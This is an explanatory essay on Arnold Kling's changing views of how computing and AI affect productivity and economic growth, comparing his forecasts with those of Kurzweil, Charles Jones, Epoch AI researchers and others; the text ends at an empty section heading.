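# Arnold Kling on AI's effects on jobs, productivity and economic growth

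## Who Kling is, and his early essays on computing and rapid growth

Arnold Kling, born in 1954, is an American economist who has written about technology and growth for a general audience since the late 1990s. He has asked whether computers, the internet and now artificial intelligence will make the whole economy grow faster, and how soon. In the early 2000s he took seriously the idea that US output per person could multiply several times within a generation. By 2025 he expected the gains from AI to come with a long lag.

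Kling earned a doctorate in economics from MIT in 1980. He then worked at the Federal Reserve Board until 1986 and at the mortgage company Freddie Mac until 1994, according to the Cato Institute's *Arnold Kling*. In April 1994 he started Homefair.com, one of the first commercial websites. Kling (2025) recalls in *To My Readers* that the Web then had only about 1,000 sites. He sold the business in 1999. From January 2003 through August 2012 he wrote for EconLog, a blog on the economics site Econlib, according to Econlib's *Arnold Kling*. His newsletter In My Tribe has appeared on Substack since November 2021, and he still posts almost every day. He values what he learned at Freddie Mac more than what he learned at MIT, and credits the job with teaching him how organizations behave. That background shows in his writing on technology, which often returns to whether people and firms will adopt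 a new machine.

### Some terms

Productivity means output per hour of work. Output per person is a country's total output divided by its whole population, including children and retired people, so it can stall while productivity rises if fewer people work. Over decades the two tend to move together, and Kling treats them that way in his early essays.

Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the last. At 2 percent a year, an economy doubles in 35 years, and at 14 percent, in a little over five. Even small differences in the rate become large differences in living standards over time. Most of the dispute in these essays is about that rate.

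Economists call a technology general-purpose when it raises productivity in many industries, as the electric motor did. Such a technology can complement workers by making their labor more valuable, as a spreadsheet does for a financial analyst, or substitute for them by doing their work instead. Economists also use these terms for machines, materials and information. Two inputs are substitutes if a producer can use more of one in place of the other.

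### The 2000 review: doubts about demand

Kling came to the subject as a skeptic. In August 2000 he reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast that computers' share of the intelligence on earth would rise from under 1 percent to over 99 percent within a century. Kurzweil based the forecast on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each innovation speeds up later ones. Better computers help engineers design better computers, and they also speed up research in biotechnology and nanotechnology, which then speed up each other.

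Kling (2000), in *Autoregressive Models*, objected mainly to the method of forecasting a variable only from its own past behavior. He had used it himself to forecast that Yahoo's page views would level off at 1.5 to 2 billion a day. He had worked out how fast the quarterly figures were growing and how fast that growth was changing, then projected both forward. Such a model works only while the underlying causes keep interacting as they did before.

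Kurzweil relied on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He relied even more on what Kling called "Moore's Corollary", that the cost of computing power halves at the same pace. His forecast required the corollary to hold after chips reached their physical limits. Kurzweil listed technologies that might replace chips, but in Kling's view gave no reason why the cost would keep halving at that pace.

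Kling preferred a structural model with supply and demand, and he took his from an industry joke in which Andy Grove of Intel works out how to create more computing power and Bill Gates of Microsoft works out how to use it up. If Gates can no longer sell people software that needs a faster machine, Grove earns too little on the next generation of chips and the halving stops. Kling's doubts were about demand, because he suspected that people could not absorb change at an ever-increasing speed. He called this obstacle "adoption drag or cultural friction". He guessed that Kurzweil's scenario was not much more reliable than the 1970s models that had predicted economic catastrophe from the depletion of natural resources.

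### The race with Medicare

By 2003 Kling sounded much more hopeful, probably partly because of the productivity figures. US productivity had grown by an average of 1.6 percent a year from 1960 through 1992. Annual growth passed 3 percent in the late 1990s and averaged about 3.8 percent from 2001 through 2004. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Now their effects were starting to show up there, and Kling had an explanation for the delay.

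In a post at Econlib (2003), Kling imagined an economy in which one sector grows at 1 percent a year and another, which starts at 0.5 percent of the total, grows at 20 percent. The whole economy in this example grows at about 1.1 percent at first, 1.5 percent after ten years, 3.6 percent after twenty and nearly 10 percent after thirty. An observer would see almost no change for a long time before the fast sector took over. Kling thought one could argue that the United States in 2003 was somewhere between the "noticeable" and "tremendous" stages.

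The example depends on an assumption about prices. When a sector's output rises by 20 percent a year, its prices usually fall, so its share of spending may hardly rise. One of Kling's readers, David Foster, had just raised a related point in the comments at Econlib (2003). Manufacturing, like agriculture before it, was becoming a smaller share of GDP, so improvements there would count for less, and Foster could not see where tenfold gains in restaurants, schools and nursing would come from. The Yale economist William Nordhaus later formally tested a version of this problem in *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth* (2017). He argued that the outcome depends mainly on how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs. If it substitutes easily, computing can take over a growing share of the economy, as in Kling's example; otherwise, the slow-growing inputs limit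 overall growth. His tests suggested that no sharp acceleration in growth was near.

Kling cared about the growth rate largely because of the federal budget. In July 2003 William Gale of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid together would eventually cost more than 19 percent of GDP, about as much as the whole federal government had usually spent since the Second World War. Gale concluded that taxes would have to rise substantially. Kling responded at Econlib in an essay called "The Great Race" (2003). He thought a tax increase on that scale could be catastrophic, so the outcome depended on whether the economy could grow faster than the cost of these programs. He described this as a contest between Moore's Law and Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. He reprinted the essay in his book *Learning Economics* (2004).

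Two uncertainties, one about technology and one about politics, gave him four scenarios. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, revives the scheme with artificial general intelligence in place of Moore's Law. In Kling's own terms it looks like this:

| | Moore's Law keeps paying off | Moore's Law fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Medicare reform** | "Capitalist Utopia": the economy wins decisively, and prudent households pay for their own retirement and health care | Slow growth, but a smaller bill for entitlements |
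| **No reform** | "Affordable Welfare State": output grows so much that the existing programs become cheap | "Economic Implosion": taxes reach levels no viable economy has borne, productive people go abroad or underground, and taxes rise again on those who remain |

A reader named Andrew brought out why the opponent was Medicare rather than Social Security. Social Security ties a new retiree's benefits to past wages, so faster growth raises what the program owes as well as what it collects. Andrew reckoned that even if wage growth doubled from the projected 1.1 percent a year, the program would still have a 75-year deficit of about 0.8 percent of payroll. "Quite right," Kling replied, and suggested linking benefits to prices instead. He added that no mechanism linked Medicare's costs to productivity, so growth could shrink that burden. This claim was too strong, because doctors and nurses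 expect their pay to keep up with everyone else's, so some of the cost of care rises with the economy.

In "Will Science Save Social Security?", an October 2003 essay, Kling argued that if the technology optimists proved right over the next quarter century, GDP would be so large that entitlement costs would look tiny beside it. But the safest course, he wrote at Econlib, was still to reform Social Security and Medicare "in case the technology optimists prove incorrect". If Congress failed to act, the country "might be lucky enough" to have science rescue it.

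A year later Kling went further, writing at Econlib (2004) that he was thinking annual economic growth would reach 10 percent in the middle of the century. Standard forecasts put it at about 2 percent. A sympathetic writer had contrasted Kling's estimate of output per person in 2100, more than $20 million, with the average of $22,900 in the published literature. Kling's reasoning, which he called simple, was that growth had sped up in each of the last three centuries and that biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing had enough potential to speed it up again.

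Historical growth rates give his forecast some support. Mark Bahner, a regular commenter, posted figures from the economist Brad DeLong showing that world output per person grew 0.18 percent a year in the late eighteenth century, 0.87 percent in the early nineteenth, 1.65 percent in the late nineteenth and 2.83 percent in the late twentieth. But the rate barely rose between 1900 and 1950, when it was 1.76 percent. Relying on these figures also means assuming that a trend will continue because it has held so far, which Kling had criticized Kurzweil for doing in 2000. Robin Hanson, an economist in Kling's circle, had made a bolder suggestion, that a new phase of growth might double world wealth every week or two. Alex Tabarrok, another economist, forwarded Hanson's paper to Kling under the heading "Arnold Kling is a pessimist!!"

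### "Kurzweilomics" and the fivefold test

In August 2005 the economist Tyler Cowen wondered whether some great new technology would make the United States expand its welfare state until it resembled those of the Gulf monarchies. Kling wrote in a post at Econlib (2005) that the question reminded him he owed readers an update on the race, perhaps after Kurzweil's next book, *The Singularity Is Near*, came out. The update appeared on October 18.

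Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, drew an economic forecast from Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil argued that the rate of technological innovation doubles every decade. Kling inferred that productivity growth would also double every decade, from 3.5 percent a year in the decade up to 2005 to 7 percent in the next decade and 14 percent in the one after. At those rates, output per worker would be more than seven times as large in 2025 as in 2005, and an average income of $35,000 would rise to more than $250,000.

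Kling inferred the numbers himself, since Kurzweil avoided growth forecasts of this kind in the book. The economist Barkley Rosser pointed out a gap in the inference the same day in the comments at Econlib (2005). Patents had been multiplying for decades, but productivity growth had changed only a little from one decade to the next, as one would expect if additional research yields less and less.

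Kling set a lower bar than sevenfold for the race itself. The economy would win if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level. Worries about the trade deficit, Social Security, Medicare and even global warming would then look trivial, and the country would easily pay off its debts.

Every step of this is conditional. Kling wrote "if Kurzweil is correct", called the scenario one he hoped for, and said he was still not comfortable watching the government pile up obligations to future retirees. His strongest support for the optimists was that the past decade's productivity figures were "reasonably consistent" with the economy winning. Readers can easily miss these conditions because FAI first quotes the passage about trivial worries without either of its "if" clauses, and restores the fivefold condition only later. FAI also presents Kling as grappling with artificial general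 intelligence, although he did not expect it. In the same essay, he said his next one would be based on his skepticism about AI. Looking back in a piece for Econlib (2009), he said he had found "a pattern of errors" in Kurzweil's predictions, and that he would probably bet against any milestones engineers set for reverse-engineering the brain.

Kling's 2004 remark about 10 percent growth was closer to a forecast of his own. Nobody can check it until mid-century, but the date for the fivefold test has already arrived.

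A fivefold rise in 20 years needs growth of about 8.4 percent a year. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, output per person in 2017 dollars was roughly $54,000 in 2005 and roughly $70,000 in 2025. It grew about 1.3 percent a year, to about 1.3 times its 2005 level. FAI's figures give a higher ratio, about 1.6, but they seem to mix price bases, because FAI labels its $44,000 for 2005 as 2009 dollars, while its $70,000 for today matches the official series in 2017 dollars. By either measure, output per person rose far less than fivefold. Productivity growth also didn't double every decade. It slowed after 2005, and averaged between 1 and 2 percent a year in both of the decades for which Kling had calculated 7 and 14 percent.

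Medicare's cost has slowly grown as a share of the economy, from less than 3 percent of GDP in 2005 to nearly 4 percent in 2024, according to its trustees. With no boom and no large reform, the country should be heading for Kling's "Economic Implosion", but that has not arrived. In that scenario the government raised taxes to pay the bill, whereas the actual government borrowed. Federal revenue was about 17 percent of GDP in both 2005 and 2024, while federal debt held by the public rose from roughly 35 percent of GDP to nearly 100 percent.

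### Kurzweil's reply: value that GDP misses

Kurzweil's own economic statements have been no more accurate. The New Atlantis pointed to his 1999 prediction that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion through 2009. The United States was in recession for half of that year. In a January 2001 essay, he wrote that the economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 percent a year, which policymakers then treated as the limit, and that recessions would probably be shallow and short. FAI finds that between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and 2021, which it attributes to the start of the housing bubble and the rebound from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s came between those two years.

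FAI traces the failure to two assumptions. The first is that analysts can forecast the pace of technical improvement by fitting an exponential curve to it. The second, which FAI considers shakier, is that better technology directly raises productivity. New technologies often lower productivity at first, and some mostly improve leisure. FAI cites work by the economist Mark Aguiar and colleagues suggesting that better video games led young men to work less.

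In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged the puzzle and attributed it to how GDP is measured. GDP counts what people pay, and people pay little or nothing for much of what computers now give them. MIT's IBM 7094 added $3.1 million to economic activity in 1963, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times as powerful adds a few hundred dollars. To estimate the missing value, Kurzweil priced the time people spend online at the minimum wage. By this method, the 35 minutes a day that American adults on social media spent on Facebook was worth $287 billion in 2020. His estimate for all social media was more than $1 trillion a year, compared with $36.1 billion of advertising revenue counted in GDP.

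He is right, as economists broadly accept, that GDP leaves out free services, but their value is far too small to meet the fivefold test. Five times the 2005 level would be about $270,000 per person. That is $200,000 more than the official figure for 2025, or some $68 trillion a year for the whole population, and Kurzweil's trillion would close less than 2 percent of that gap. Even the trillion probably overstates progress, because people who now scroll through social media used to spend much of that time on television or magazines, and the same method would have put a large value on those hours too.

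Kling's race has another difficulty, which would remain even if the hidden value were enormous. Medicare pays hospitals in dollars, and the government raises those dollars by taxing wages, profits and sales. If most of what computing produces reaches people as free entertainment and conversation, they may be much better off than GDP suggests while the Treasury collects nothing extra. FAI describes one way some of this value could become taxable. Companies could learn enough about each customer to charge close to what the service is worth to that customer. The value would then show up in GDP, and customers would keep less of it.

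## Kling's 2025 argument that productivity gains will come slowly

Twenty years after "Kurzweilomics", Kling expected much less from technology in the near term. He gave his reasons on June 30, 2025, in a nine-point newsletter column, "AI and economic growth: Short-term vs. long-term constraints". The full text is in New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025). Kling thought AI would very probably raise productivity in many industries, but only after a delay. He thought the size of the long-run gain would depend on health care and education, where he expected gains to take decades.

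### The price of light

Kling was responding to Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics who spent three years in the European Parliament. Garicano was arguing with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. On June 20, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surged more easily than expected in the group's model of AI automation. In the model, annual GDP growth exceeds 20 percent once AI automates roughly 30 percent of tasks. Six days later, in Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?*, Garicano called such predictions too optimistic.

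His example of light came from a social media thread. By his figures, light had become some 40,000 times cheaper since 1800, but people used "maybe 100x" more of it. Spending on light would then have fallen to 1/400 of its old level, and another breakthrough in lighting would hardly affect the economy.

The figure of 100 was a guess, and probably too low. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes Nordhaus's calculation that an American at the time of the Revolution would have had to work about five hours to buy as much light as a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour, compared with less than a second in 1992. But it also quotes Jeff Tsao and coworkers at Sandia, a US national laboratory, who found that demand for lighting had grown almost enough to cancel the energy that better lamps saved. If so, spending on light fell much less than Garicano supposed.

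Kling disliked the example for a different reason, which was that he didn't think better lighting was a general-purpose technology. Even the electric bulb, which arguably did appear suddenly, would not raise productivity everywhere. Still, he accepted Garicano's broader point. Productivity in food and manufactured goods has grown faster than demand for many decades, so their relative prices have fallen, while in health care and education demand has outgrown productivity and relative prices have risen.

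### Cost disease

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why such sectors become more expensive, an effect known as cost disease. A string quartet needs the same number of musicians and the same time to play a piece as it did 200 years ago, but the musicians' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Garicano gives the example of hairdressers, who earn far more than they did in 1950 because other industries became more productive. Sectors with slow productivity growth take a larger share of spending, which, as Institut Avant-garde's *Baumol le remède pire que la maladie* (2026) points out, lowers productivity growth in the whole economy.

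The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Illustrative economy | Calculation | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of spending is in a sector with 10 percent productivity growth, the rest in sectors with 1 percent | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 | 2.8% |
| Falling prices cut the fast sector's share to a tenth | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 | 1.9% |
| Health care and education, a quarter of spending, then speed up from 1 to 3 percent | 0.1 × 10 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.65 × 1 | 2.4% |
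| Health care and education speed up to 10 percent instead | 0.1 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.65 × 1 | 4.15% |

The fast sector improves equally fast in the first two rows, but economic growth is almost a percentage point lower in the second because the sector's share of spending is smaller. That share falls only if buyers respond weakly to lower prices. If they bought enough extra to keep it at a fifth, growth would stay at 2.8 percent. The growth in the last row could not continue for long either, since cheaper health care and education would eventually shrink as a share of spending too.

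In his 2003 example of a fast-growing sector, Kling ignored falling prices, but his 2025 argument centers on relative prices.

Kling wrote that the electric motor raised productivity faster in manufacturing than in health care or education. Computers and the internet, he said, had their big effect in finance and logistics, and he gave Wall Street, Walmart and Amazon as examples. He put the odds that AI is another general-purpose technology at 90 percent.

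We can't tell from the label how large the gains will be. In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado says growth in total factor productivity (the part of output that extra labor and capital don't explain) has been dismal since 2005. He says the faster growth between 1995 and 2005 arguably came from China's economic opening, not from computers. If he is right, AI could spread to every industry without changing growth much.

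### Two or three decades for health care and education

Kling called AI's potential in health care and education "quite high". But he said the long-run gain will come only when productivity in those sectors grows faster than demand, so that relative prices fall and workers move elsewhere. He would bet that this is at least two or three decades away.

This condition combines two changes that could happen years apart. Suppose demand for health care and education grows 4 percent a year in the third row of the table. With productivity growing 3 percent, these sectors would still need about 1 percent more hours of work each year. But their productivity would already be growing faster than the economy's average, so their relative prices would be falling. Growth in the whole economy would also be half a point higher. Kling could therefore win his bet even if AI had helped hospitals and schools a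 good deal by 2045.

Kling did not explain how he arrived at the number of decades. Garicano's work offers some reasons for a long wait. Elder care requires people to be present, and age-related public spending in Europe is projected to rise from 25 percent of GDP to 29 percent by 2070. In a later podcast, Epoch AI's *Luis Garicano not so simple macroeconomics of AI*, he said that AI can propose any number of new proteins, but a medicine still needs regulators' approval and doctors who are willing to use it. He also expected lawyers' and doctors' associations to protect their members' work by getting the law to require it.

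Garicano also described an extreme case in which AI made medical and legal services free. Patients and clients would benefit enormously, but those services' contribution to GDP would disappear.

Finally, Kling thought long-run comparisons of GDP were "not at all precise" because the mix of goods changes so much. He doubted that a single number was enough to compare an economy of horseshoes and wheat with one of smartphones and pizza delivery. His own fivefold test was such a comparison, though over only 20 years.

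AI itself shows how large the problem can be. In Marginal Revolution's *AI in GDP* (2026), Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that US production of AI was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of GDP, and that it is growing at roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. Multiplying that rate by the sector's share, as in the table, would add about 20 points to US growth in one year, when official growth was about 2 percent. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) suggests that one reason for the gap may be that extra speed and power are worth less and less to users beyond some point.

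### Why general-purpose technologies take time

Kling expected AI's gains to lag in the short run because of "slow diffusion and cultural resistance", which he said always delay a general-purpose technology. Tractors, for example, spread slowly even though they were very useful. Only 4 percent of American farms had one by 1920, according to Autopoesis' *Machina Economica III*, but mechanized farming eventually raised US GDP by 8 percent.

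Firms can often buy a new technology faster than they can reorganize to use it well. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. While a firm reorganizes, its employees spend hours on work that produces nothing to sell yet, so measured productivity can dip. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned that AI could cause such a dip, as The Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* recounts.

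Cultural resistance is harder to measure. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in *Technological inertia in economic history* that a system needs some resistance to change, or it would fall into chaos. As a result, it often passes over good changes too. Kling had given a smaller example in May 2025, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Where did the Solow residual go?* (2025). Robert Solow, who made the famous remark about computers and productivity, never used a personal computer or email. He wrote on paper and had a secretary type his letters. Kling thought the biggest barrier to using chatbots productively was "lack of imagination".

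In surveys described in the Washington Examiner's *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, managers blamed slow adoption on more mundane obstacles: poor and scattered data, disconnected IT systems and trouble measuring results. The delay probably also differs between countries. Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* attributes the US lead over Europe partly to competition, which drives badly managed firms out of business sooner, and partly to looser employment rules.

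### The figures so far

US data are consistent with the lag Kling predicts, but they would also be consistent with AI having little effect on productivity. According to The Overshoot, official data imply that output per hour was about 2 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2025, well above the average growth of 1.1 percent in the 2010s.

AI probably did not start the improvement. Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and productivity* dates the faster pace, about 2.2 percent a year, to mid-2022. ChatGPT had not come out yet, and AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Americans had been changing jobs and starting businesses at higher rates since the pandemic, which may explain part of the faster growth. AI could have helped sustain the pace since then.

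In early 2026 Brynjolfsson put the increase in US productivity at roughly 2.7 percent. He argued that the economy was moving from heavy investment into a "harvest phase", according to Exponential View (2026). The later figure of about 2 percent doesn't support him, but one year's figure is weak evidence either way. As The Overshoot explains, statisticians calculate output per hour from separate data on spending, prices and hours, all of which have errors and get revised. An effect of a few tenths of a point could easily go unnoticed. Conversable Economist's *Some evidence on AI productivity and labor markets* (2026) called the evidence "pretty thin" in February.

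Adoption is easier to see, though estimates depend on what counts as use. Most firms now use AI in at least one part of the business, according to the Washington Examiner, but they have got much further with experimenting than with putting it to work. *The pause before the gale*, published in Faster, Please!, quotes a bank's report that put regular use at only about 10 percent of firms in late 2025. Such limited use makes slow diffusion a plausible reason for AI's small effect on the national figures.

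### The case for a shorter lag

AI may take less time than tractors or electric motors did. A farmer had to buy a tractor, and a factory owner had to rebuild, but an office worker can open a chatbot on a computer the firm already owns. That helps explain why most firms had at least tried AI within about four years of ChatGPT's release.

AI also improves while it spreads. Faster, Please! reports that METR, a group that tests AI models, found that the length of task an AI system can complete on its own doubles roughly every seven months. A firm that subscribed to a chatbot in 2024 has since received much more capable models without buying new equipment.

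Garicano thinks that as long as a person has to check the AI's work, that person's time limits how much gets done. Once the AI can do a job without supervision, he expects "a discrete jump" in output in that profession, and until then everyone could think nothing was happening. If he is right, modest national figures are little help in predicting how soon the lag will end.

These arguments are strongest for software and office work, where firms can adopt a better model quickly, and weaker for hospitals and schools, because a better model doesn't change licensing rules or who pays the bills. Fast-improving technology also hasn't always brought faster growth. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economist in the late 1960s who sees more people going to university and engineers using computers to design better computers. That economist could reasonably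 have predicted that growth would double, but in the United States it slumped after 1970.

### Kling's later posts

In *AI and the Economy* (February 2026), Kling discussed the writer Freddie deBoer's offer to bet that the economy would stay basically "normal" through February 2029. According to a reader's comment on Kling's newsletter, Kling gave deBoer a 60 percent chance of winning. The remaining 40 percent chance of an abnormal economy can be consistent with Kling's expectation of slow gains, because deBoer proposed to judge the bet by unemployment, wages and inequality as well as GDP. DeBoer could lose the bet because of a severe recession, without any productivity boom.

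Six months later, Kling (2026), in *AI links 8/21/2026*, quoted the economist Charles Jones, who argues that weak links, the steps in production that are hard to improve, will delay the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) took its title from the same argument. Kling called it "a fairly standard economist's take" and gave no new date of his own for health care and education. He also thought universities were no longer in the lead with AI, though they had been far ahead of business in using the internet when he launched his website in 1994.

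## Kling compared with explosive-growth forecasters, Tyler Cowen and Charles Jones

In August 2026, Kling called Charles Jones's essay on AI and growth a standard economist's take and added only that Jones hedges. Jones considers both a drastic acceleration and "business as usual" possible, and expects to be wrong on many points.

The mechanism in the essay is standard economics, but the range of outcomes is less standard. Jones thinks US growth, which has been about 2 percent a year for 150 years, could eventually exceed 5 percent.

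### Jones's two scenarios

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) describes two extremes for the next 25 to 30 years. In the first, AI makes software engineers more productive and then takes over most coding. AI systems help write better algorithms, and companies run billions of them as research assistants. These assistants design better chips, medicines and robots, and the robots take over physical work. Jones notes that the early steps have already begun and that no single step looks impossible.

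In the second scenario, AI is one more invention in a long series. Electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet transformed daily life, but US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. New ideas get harder to find, so the economy may have needed each of those inventions just to maintain that rate. AI might help maintain it for a few more decades.

Jones expects a future somewhere between the two, but he leans toward the first over a long enough period. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he said AI would change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. He now has a stake in the question, because he has been a paid employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, since June 30, 2026, while on leave from Stanford. Anthropic approached him when the essay was already in proof.

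### Weak links

Jones expects weak links, the hard-to-improve steps in production, to hold growth back. The economist Michael Kremer called a similar idea the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, for example, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, and Jones estimates that an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

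Suppose a report takes an hour to produce, with half the hour spent on tasks AI can do and half on tasks only a person can do. If AI makes its half instant, the worker finishes two reports an hour instead of one. Making the AI better at its tasks then adds nothing, because they already take no time.

If the whole economy worked like this, output could at most double. A doubling spread over ten years would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, and one spread over thirty years would add 2.3. The same AI could produce a historic boom or a long, moderate improvement, depending on how fast firms adopt it. The lag Kling expects would therefore affect the size of annual growth as well as its timing.

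The example assumes that every report needs the same half hour of human work, and that everyone whose tasks disappear can do the remaining ones. Jones has an illustration with a smaller gain, which Conversable Economist describes. If AI replaced all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs in his calculation, GDP would rise by only 19 percent. The gains probably differ because of what happens to the displaced workers. A standard weak-link formula gives 19 percent if none of them move to other tasks and extra output of one task can do little to make up for a shortage of another.

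Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built the idea into a model and fitted it to US data. Firms in the model use people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. Switching to a machine brings no gain at first, because the two cost the same at that point. The gain comes later, as the machine improves and the person hardly does. On any given task, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, total factor productivity in private business would have grown 87 percent less through 2023.

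One of Jones and Tonetti's inputs, their measure of which tasks firms had automated in each year, is shaky because they got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

They then ran the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones summarizes this as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"

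Kling's account fits this mechanism well. Health care and education are large and hard to improve, and his estimate of two or three decades for them roughly matches Jones's 25 to 30 years. But Kling also attributes part of the delay to culture, which the model leaves out by assuming that firms switch to machines as soon as machines are cheaper. If real firms hesitate, as Kling expects, growth would pick up even more slowly than Jones and Tonetti calculate.

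### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, make the opposing case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30 percent above its highest previous level, a definition that excludes a rebound from a disaster. They see three ways AI could cause it.

The first is a feedback loop. Investors can pay for more factories but not for more people, so labor limits growth. If AI can do people's work, investors can pay for more labor too. Doubling the machines and AI workers would then roughly double output. AI researchers would also find new ideas that raise output further, and the extra output would fund still more AI workers. The loop can continue even as new ideas get harder to find. On the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth accelerates as long as doubling the machines and AI workers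 raises output by more than about 60 percent.

The second is how fast the AI workforce could grow, even without new ideas. They put the hardware for one AI worker at about $15,000, based on estimates of how much computation a human brain does. In their model, an economy that saved a fifth of its income would then grow by more than 30 percent a year. The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If a brain does ten times as much computation, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, although hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots.

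The third is a one-time jump in output from automating many tasks quickly. It follows the arithmetic of the report example, extended here to larger shares of work:

| Share of working time AI makes instant | Output multiplies by at most | Added growth per year, over 10 years | Added growth per year, over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 99% | 100 | 58% | 17% |

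These figures assume that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of the remaining work, an assumption that Erdil and Besiroglu relax. In their formula, automation multiplies output by f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where f is the share of tasks that AI cannot cheaply do. The number ρ is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more easily one task can make up for a shortage of another. With ρ at −1, which they consider plausible, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by four instead of two, and automating nine tenths multiplies it by 100 instead of ten.

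So weak links can coexist with explosive growth if AI takes over nearly everything within about a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the change could take much longer. The formula also treats AI's capacity as unlimited, whereas they thought all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most. They consider this argument the least robust of their three.

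They discuss other obstacles more briefly. Many critics say that land or energy will run short, but in their view few quantify how much this would limit growth. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s England restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got around the rules. That history shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country will let AI practice medicine at home, which is closer to Kling's concern. Overall, they give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

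### Replies to Jones in 2026

Some of Jones's critics accept that weak links exist but think AI will remove them sooner than he does. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is particular to AI, since a growth economist would have recognized its building blocks ten years ago. The objection is fair for the slower simulation, which assumes AI will spread through the economy the way earlier machines did. If AI can learn new tasks without anyone designing a new machine for each one, the past may be a poor guide.

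Perhaps the best support for the fast-growth side comes from a paper Jones co-wrote. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out three scenarios to 2030 for Anthropic's research institute. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) lists the scenarios' growth rates as 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year. In the fastest, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI. Growth reaches double digits even though the model includes weak links and leaves out much of the feedback between research and automation. But Korinek, Jones and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and call none of them a prediction. The fastest scenario shows how much AI would have to do, and how soon, for growth to be that fast.

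Some forecasters think AI could be that capable soon. Korinek and colleagues compare their fastest scenario with accounts such as "AI 2027", published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027. "AI 2027" is mainly about AI's capabilities, not GDP, so someone could accept it and still agree with Jones about growth.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, take roughly that position. They think AI's capabilities are already exploding, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, and point out that 4.7 percent would double the economy in 15 years. They contrast their view with expectations in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher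 there, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy and speed up research, firms must invest and find buyers, and cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. People must also keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, a condition close to Kling's argument about relative prices. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

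Kling's 2025 column likewise sided with those who thought Epoch AI's forecasts too optimistic. His points about demand and adoption are a good answer to the one-time jump, which depends on speed, but a weaker answer to the feedback loop. If AI researchers kept finding better ways to treat patients and teach children, the slow sectors would speed up. Kling once took this prospect seriously, in his essays on Kurzweil, and his later argument gives no reason it could not happen after his two or three decades have passed.

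### Cowen's slow take-off

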